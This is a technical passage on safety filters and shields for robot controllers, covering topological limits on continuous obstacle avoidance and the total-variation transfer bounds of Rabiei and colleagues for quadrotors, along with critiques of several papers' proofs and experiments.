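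With one obstacle the Euler characteristic is zero, so a robot could circle the obstacle forever. This changes if the robot must come to rest at a goal. When the motion points inward at every boundary of a room with n obstacles, the Poincaré-Hopf theorem implies that the signed count of standstill points is 1 − n. A stable goal counts as +1, and a saddle, which the robot approaches along one line and leaves along another, counts as −1. In the typical case where each standstill point counts as +1 or −1, the room must therefore contain at least n saddles. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) also reports at least one saddle per obstacle when the obstacles are round. At best, a continuous policy can then reach the goal from almost every starting point.

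*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) found that safety filters can get stuck in a similar way in simulated parking. A learned policy proposed four routes to different parking spaces and gave each a weight. One filter corrected only the route with the highest weight. A second corrected each route separately and chose the one with the best predicted return. The third, the paper's own proposal, looked for the safe trajectory with the highest probability under all four routes combined. In half of the tests, a wall blocked the routes that the policy initially preferred. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 50 for filters that planned 1 or 2 seconds ahead.

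| Filter | Blocked, 1 s | Blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each route separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All routes together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters caused a collision, but in the blocked layout the car did not reach a parking space with either of the first two. The combined filter could move to another route without an explicit switching rule, and it solved only one optimization problem per step. However, Jun and Joa do not guarantee recursive feasibility.

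Being able to stop is not always enough even for safety. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, consider a wheeled robot that films an experiment and must stay within a certain range of it, not face away from it and avoid at least one obstacle. They require the robot to move back into the interior of the permitted set whenever it reaches the edge, and they prove that no continuous policy that depends only on the state can do this.

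The proof supposes that such a policy exists and adds a slight sideways drift to the robot's motion. The combined motion would still point inward at the edge, so in some state the robot would have to cancel the drift exactly. But its wheels can't move it sideways, so no such policy exists. A robot that never moves would stay in the permitted set, but it couldn't recover after a disturbance pushed it to the edge.

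### Remembering or randomizing the choice

Memory solves this problem only if it can store a choice between separate options. A clock doesn't help the car in the example, because if a time-varying policy is Lipschitz in the state at every moment, the car's offset at the obstacle still depends continuously on where it starts. The same holds for a memory that begins at the same value in every run and changes continuously.

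Storing each decision also protects the discontinuous controller against sensor errors. If the position reading can be wrong by 1 centimeter, a car near the center line may repeatedly misjudge which side it is on and steer back and forth until it hits the obstacle. Holding each decision for 0.1 seconds prevents this, because the car moves 10 centimeters in that time and can no longer mistake its side.

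Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, use a form of hysteresis for the same purpose. Their planner keeps the side it chose for passing each obstacle at the previous step unless another combination's cost is clearly lower, normally by more than 20 percent of the average of the two costs. With four obstacles, there are 16 combinations of left and right. The original planner solves an optimization problem for each, while theirs has a neural network propose one and compares it only with the previous choice. In 100 simulated runs, their planner achieved 93 percent of the original's success rate. It took 18.6 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, while the original took 35.5 on sixteen.

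A random choice can satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Suppose the controller randomly picks full left or full right steering once and holds it, and the probability of going right rises linearly from 0 at half a meter left of center to 1 at half a meter right. Every car clears the obstacle. In the Wasserstein distance that Pirotta and colleagues use, this policy has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Two cars that start a millimeter apart can end up 4 meters apart, but the distributions of their final positions differ by only 5 millimeters. A model can therefore predict average results well even if it can't predict which side a particular car will take.

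The controller must store the result of the draw. If it drew again at every step, the left and right moves could cancel out and leave the car in front of the obstacle.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action in several steps. They note that safe actions often form separate groups, so a policy with a single normal distribution puts some probability on the unsafe actions between them. Their policy steered a simulated quadrotor around obstacles on one side in some runs and on the other side in others, from nearly the same starting state. In a driving task, a diffusion policy earned a higher reward and scored lower on a measure of violations than a policy with a normal distribution, when both had the same safety objective.

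Diffusion doesn't entirely remove the gap. A neural network turns noise into actions continuously, so if some noise values lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, some in between lead straight ahead, though training can make these values very unlikely. Li and colleagues tested safety only in simulation, and they warn that their method depends on a learned safety estimate whose error is hard to bound.

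### What this means for smoothing a shield

Liu and colleagues describe Lipschitz continuity of the control input as necessary for a theoretical guarantee of safety, but on the road, requiring it can make safety impossible. De Sa and Ames help explain the difference by proving that a smooth safe controller exists if the system has a strict barrier function, meaning that some action always satisfies the barrier condition with some margin. Their proof assumes unlimited inputs and continuous dynamics that are linear in the action.

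No smooth barrier function can keep the constant-speed car away from the obstacle. Any such function would surround the obstacle with a smooth-edged unsafe region. The edge runs straight across the road at the point the car would reach first. Steering there has no immediate effect on the car's distance to the edge, so the car enters the unsafe region however it steers.

The region from which the car can no longer escape has a sharp tip on the center line, 1 second before the obstacle. Only full left and full right steering are safe at the tip, so a shield that intervenes only there must make its steering command jump by 2. A shield that can brake can avoid the jump but may leave the car stuck. If the shield can only steer, the designer can still choose when it switches. Deciding 2 seconds before the obstacle leaves at least 1 meter of clearance for model error, while deciding 1 second before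 leaves none for a car on the center line.

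## A quadrotor policy transferred from a simplified model

The average behavior of a controller that steers left or right at random can be easy to predict even when no single run is. Comparing the probabilities of whole runs, instead of the distance between two runs, goes further and removes the continuity condition on the policy altogether, but it requires noise in the dynamics.

### Runs that coincide

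The comparison uses total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Suppose a model and a real system start from the same distribution of states and use the same policy. Let v be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Let V(t) be the distance between their distributions over whole runs of t steps.

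The probability of a run has three factors: the probability of the run up to the last step, the probability of the next state, and the probability that the policy then picks the next action. The third factor is the same number in both systems, because they share the policy and the run fixes the state. It sums to 1 over all possible actions, so it drops out. If p and P are the first two factors on the real system and q and Q those on the model, the remaining difference is

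pP − qQ = p(P − Q) + (p − q)Q.

The first term is at most v and the second is at most V(t − 1), so V(t) ≤ V(t − 1) + v. After t steps, the distance is therefore at most t·v.

Unlike the error recursion, this bound doesn't depend on how differently the policy acts in two neighboring states. One can pair the random outcomes of the two systems so that their runs coincide as often as possible. While the runs coincide, the policy receives the same state and picks the same action in both, even if its choice would change abruptly in a nearby state. At each step the runs separate with probability at most v, and from then on the bound assumes that they have nothing in common. The bound therefore grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially.

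If each step of the cart with the threshold shield includes added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is wrong by 0.001, then v is about 0.04. The probability of any event in the first ten steps, such as crossing the limit, then differs by at most 0.4 between the model and the cart. After about 25 steps the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative. This guarantee is weak, but the recursion gave no finite bound for this shield.

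The policy cancels only if it is the same function of the same state in both systems. A shield counts as part of the policy, so the argument fails if the shield uses a different dynamics model on each system.

### Noise in place of continuity

For normal noise with standard deviation σ and a small prediction error m, the total variation distance is about 0.4·m/σ, so halving the noise doubles the distance. Without noise, the distance is 1 for any nonzero error, so the bound gives no information after one step. The proof replaces a condition on the policy with a condition on the dynamics: the next-state distributions of the model and the real system must overlap almost completely.

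A designer could add noise on purpose, but noise can push a machine over its limits. Keeping the chance of crossing a limit below 1 in 10,000 per step requires a margin of about 3.7σ. With σ = 0.1, the cart would lose only 0.004 per step in total variation, but it would have to stay 0.37 away from the limit, which is 3.7 times the length of a single step.

### Treating the tilt as a command

A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting. Its tilt, or attitude, affects its position and velocity but isn't affected by them. Control engineers call such a system a *cascade*, with the attitude as the inner state and the position and velocity as the outer state. Rabiei and colleagues use this structure to train a policy on a simpler model, where the policy chooses the tilt directly, as if the drone could take any attitude instantly. On the full system, the policy's output is used as a command, and a conventional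 low-level controller turns the drone to follow it.

Whenever the real tilt equals the commanded one, the outer state evolves in exactly the same way in both systems. The tracking error, the difference between the two tilts, is thus the only source of divergence. The theorem uses four constants:

- L converts tracking error into total variation distance. If the tilt is off by some amount, the next-state distributions differ by at most L times that amount.
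- α, which is below 1, is the fraction of the average tracking error that can survive each step.
- β is the tracking error added per unit of change in the command.
- D limits the expected total change in the command over the whole run.

A change of size d in the command adds an error of βd, of which αβd remains one step later, then α²βd, and so on. These errors sum to βd/(1 − α). An initial tracking error e₀ contributes e₀/(1 − α) in the same way. Multiplying by L and adding up the one-step distances bounds the total variation distance between whole runs. If the policy stays safe on the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays safe on the full system with probability at least

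1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The policy can be discontinuous, but abrupt commands weaken the guarantee through D. Suppose L = 0.05, α = 0.5, β = 1, e₀ = 0 and δ = 0.025, and let the commanded tilt jump between −0.2 and +0.2 radians. Each jump of 0.4 radians lowers the guarantee by 0.05·0.4/0.5 = 0.04. A bang-bang maneuver with a single switch has a guarantee of 0.935. After 24 jumps the guarantee is 0.015, and after 25 it is vacuous. A command that switches at every 0.05-second step reaches 25 jumps in 1.25 seconds.

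The penalty depends only on the total change, so ten gradual changes of 0.04 add as much as one jump of 0.4. Smoothness therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for a Lipschitz policy that swings slowly back and forth. Only β = 0 would remove it. *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2024), an earlier paper on lost reward instead of safety, points out that the low-level controller would then need the next command in advance. For a simple first-order attitude controller with gain K and time step Δt, the paper derives β = 1 and α = e^(−KΔt). The value α = 0.5 corresponds to a gain of about 14 per second.

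The value of 0.05 for L is optimistic. Near hover, a tilt error of θ radians changes the sideways velocity by about 0.49·θ meters per second in one step of 0.05 seconds. If gusts add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the velocity at each step, L is about 0.2/σ. For L to be 0.05, the gusts would have to change the velocity by about 4 meters per second, twenty times a second. If σ is 0.1 meters per second, L is about 2, and a single jump of 0.4 radians makes the bound vacuous.

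### Failures with a slow attitude controller

Rabiei and colleagues tested the transfer on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The policy had to fly to the point (9, 9) without letting the horizontal position exceed 9, so the goal lay on the limit. They trained the policy on the simplified model, then ran it on the full dynamics with attitude controllers that varied in speed (natural frequency ω_n from 2 to 12 radians per second) and damping (ratio ζ from 0.2 to 1). They ran 100 starts for each pair of values.

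Failures occurred only where ω_n was at most 5 and ζ at most 0.6. These controllers also had the largest average tracking errors. A slow, weakly damped controller is still correcting its tilt when the drone should be stopping, which probably made the drone overshoot a goal that had no margin for overshoot. For every other pair, all 100 runs were safe, which is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

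Better tracking went with fewer failures in these results, which is the direction the theorem predicts. The paper presents them as validating the theorem, but they can't test its bound because the simulated dynamics contain no noise. Without noise, any tracking error gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite L exists. The experiment's δ of 0.025 also limits a different quantity from the theorem's δ. The theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole run to be at most δ. The training program instead compared δ with the discounted number of unsafe steps divided by the length of the run, so a policy that was unsafe in one step out of forty could have passed.

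The experiment also does not isolate D, as Rabiei and colleagues acknowledge. The commands depend on the drone's position, which depends on how well the controller tracked earlier commands. In their 2024 experiments with a low gain, the tilt lagged behind the command and the policy varied its commands more. A sluggish controller can therefore raise both α and D. This makes D hard to bound before the drone flies, unless a rate limiter caps the change in the command at each step.

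### When the tilt depends on the position

One step in the proof is wrong as written. Rabiei and colleagues compute the distribution of the next outer state by averaging over the possible tilts, weighting each by its overall probability at that time. This is valid only if the tilt is independent of the position, the velocity and the command. According to the appendix of the 2024 paper, the step needs the tilt to be independent of the command, but the controller is designed to make the tilt follow the command. Past tilts also determine the velocity, so the tilt is not independent of the velocity either.

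The error matters for the intermediate result, which bounds the one-step distance in every state by L times the average tracking error. Suppose the tilt is off by 0.4 just after a switch and exact otherwise, and one step in a hundred follows a switch. The average error is then 0.004, so with L = 0.05 the result would limit the distance to 0.0002 in every state, but just after a switch the distance can reach 0.02.

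The theorem still holds. For any fixed history of positions, velocities and commands, the two next-state distributions differ by at most L times the expected tracking error given that history. In the split above, the term p(P − Q) already weights each history by its probability p on the real system. The proof therefore requires only the average of these expected errors over all histories, which is the ordinary average tracking error, however strongly the tilt and the position are correlated. Summing over time gives the same bound with the same constants.

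### Simulating futures in a learned model

The same kind of argument supports *approximate model-based shielding*, a method for robots whose dynamics must be learned from camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, apply it to simulated robots that drive to a goal past hazards. Before each action, the shield uses the learned model to simulate many random futures in which the nominal policy stays in control. It allows the action if a large enough share of these futures stays safe for n steps. Otherwise it applies an action from a backup policy, which is also learned.

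The guarantee limits the error in the estimated probability of safety to ε, half of it for the model and half for the sampling. Goodall and Belardinelli measure model error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart is m²/(2σ²). Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence of κ into a total variation distance of at most √(κ/2). Over n steps these distances add up to n·√(κ/2), which is at most ε/2 if

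κ ≤ ε²/(2n²).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, covers the other half of the error tolerance ε. It requires at least (2/ε²)·ln(2/q) simulated futures, where q is the accepted chance that the sampling error exceeds ε/2. No Lipschitz constant appears, because the nominal policy is the same in the learned model and in reality.

The proof incorrectly bounds the difference in the probability of staying safe by the distance between the average distributions of states over the n steps. Consider two systems that are each unsafe with probability 0.1 at every step. The first system's condition is chosen randomly at the start and never changes, while the second's is chosen again, independently, at every step. Their average distributions are identical, but over 30 steps the first stays safe with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.04. The stated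 guarantee still holds, because comparing whole runs, as in the cascade theorem, gives the same n·√(κ/2).

This assumption is demanding. The experiments used ε = 0.09 and n = 30, which allows a divergence of at most 0.0000045. For normal distributions, the predicted mean could be off by only 0.3 percent of the standard deviation in every state. KL divergences add up along a run, so Pinsker's inequality can be applied once to the whole run instead of at each step. This gives √(nκ/2) and raises the permitted error to 1.6 percent. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety. Training reduces the divergence between the model's predictions and its later estimates, but only on average over the data.

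They also sampled fewer futures than the theorem requires. With q = 0.01 it requires 1,309, and they used 512, which would be enough with exact dynamics, where it requires 328. With 512 futures, sampling alone can account for an error of 0.072, leaving 0.018 for the model. The simulated futures were also only 15 steps long, and a learned estimate of later violations covered the rest of the horizon.

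Even a perfect estimate would describe only how the nominal policy behaves if it runs unshielded for the next n steps. Nothing guarantees that the backup policy can bring the robot to safety once the check fails, whereas recovery-based shielding checks that its backup can do this. The shield still prevented many violations during training. The table compares its simplest version with an unshielded method that uses the same kind of learned model and penalizes violations. The figures are averages over five training runs.

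| Task | Violations, shielded | Violations, penalty only | Return, shielded | Return, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded version in the table also penalizes the nominal policy for violations. Without this penalty, returns varied widely between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the nominal policy kept heading for the goal through a hazard while the shield kept braking, so the two worked against each other at the hazard's edge.

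### How often the state lies near a switch

Such a conflict keeps the robot close to the switching surface, where a small position error can change the action completely. How often this happens depends on how likely the state is to be near the surface.

Let the policy have the Lipschitz constant L_π on each side of a switching surface, and let J be the largest jump across it. Suppose that the density of states near the surface is at most ρ, meaning that the state lies within a small distance r of the surface with probability at most 2ρr. Now compare the action at the real state with the action at a model state that is a distance e away. If both states are on the same side, the actions differ by at most L_π·e. If they are on opposite sides, the difference can be larger by J, but then the real state must lie within e of the surface, which has a probability of at most 2ρe. The expected difference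 between the actions is therefore at most

(L_π + 2ρJ)·e.

The sum in parentheses replaces the policy's Lipschitz constant in the error recursion, which then bounds the average gap. The sum is finite for any jump, provided that states don't concentrate at the surface.

The undisturbed cart with the threshold shield has L_π = 0 and J = 2. If its starting position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then ρ = 1 and the sum is 4. But the shield soon moves all the carts into the band between 0.8 and 1, which raises ρ to 5 and the sum to 20. Since the action moves the cart by 0.1 per unit, the recursion's growth factor for the average gap rises from 1.4 to 3. The true factor in the band is about 2 when the gap is small and the second cart is always ahead. In the worst case, with the carts 0.001 apart on either side of the threshold, the factor was 199.

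A faster shield holds the cart in a narrower band. If the shield acts ten times as often and the cart moves a tenth as far each time, the band is 0.02 wide and ρ is 50. The growth factor per step is still 3, but there are ten times as many steps per second. In the limit, the cart slides along the threshold, all the probability is on the surface, and no finite ρ exists. A barrier filter can also hold a machine at its limit, but in that case J is zero and the density has no effect.

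An average over starting positions can also hide a run that goes wrong repeatedly. An undisturbed cart at 0.8995 moves to 0.9995 and back forever, so it is within 0.001 of the threshold at every second step. For the recursion to hold over many steps, the density must be at most ρ given all earlier steps. Fresh noise at each step can ensure this. Normal noise with standard deviation σ keeps the density below 0.4/σ, but with σ = 0.01 this bound is 40 and the growth factor is 17.

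### Counting the jumps nearby

Research on tuning algorithms has a similar condition. A greedy knapsack program may rank items by a formula with one adjustable parameter. A tiny change in that parameter can reorder the items and abruptly change the value of the packed knapsack. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) studies how to choose such a parameter over a series of T problems. For each problem, performance is a function of the parameter that is Lipschitz except at its jumps. The T functions are *(w, k)-dispersed* if every ball of radius w contains jumps from at most k of them.

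Moving the parameter by up to w from its best value then lowers the total performance by at most Hk + TLw, where H is the largest possible performance on one problem and L is the Lipschitz constant between jumps. The jumps and the smooth parts contribute separate terms, as in the density bound.

The idea also applies to a controlled run if we consider how a small shift in the state would change the action at each step. Suppose the switching surface lies within w of the real state at no more than k of the T steps. If the model's state always stays within w of the real state, the total difference between its actions and the real ones is at most kJ + T·L_π·w. This version needs no probabilities, since an engineer can count k in a recorded run. For the cart that alternates between 0.8995 and 0.9995, k is half of the steps.

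Balcan and colleagues also prove that random jumps tend to disperse. If the locations of T jumps are independent and each has a probability density of at most κ, an interval of width w probably contains no more than about Twκ jumps, plus a term that grows like √T. The states of a controlled machine are not independent, because each one depends on the last, and a shield strengthens this dependence.

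Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, state the condition in a form that suits such systems. They study a program that learns dynamics with jumps, such as those of a robot hand making and breaking contact, while the robot is operating. If the states keep crossing a boundary whose location the program doesn't know, an adversary can make the program's total squared error grow in proportion to time. They rule this out by assuming *directional smoothness*, which means that, given the past, the probability that the next state lies within r of any given flat surface is at most r divided by a constant. This bounds ρ for every flat surface at once, and Gaussian noise satisfies it with a constant that doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

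Under this and some further assumptions, the average error per step shrinks toward zero. With an added stability condition, the same holds for simulated trajectories of several steps, with the error measured in Wasserstein distance. Block and colleagues note that the system may still switch at a constant rate, as long as it rarely lands close to a boundary. By contrast, the bound in the cascade theorem grows with every change of command, wherever the drone is.
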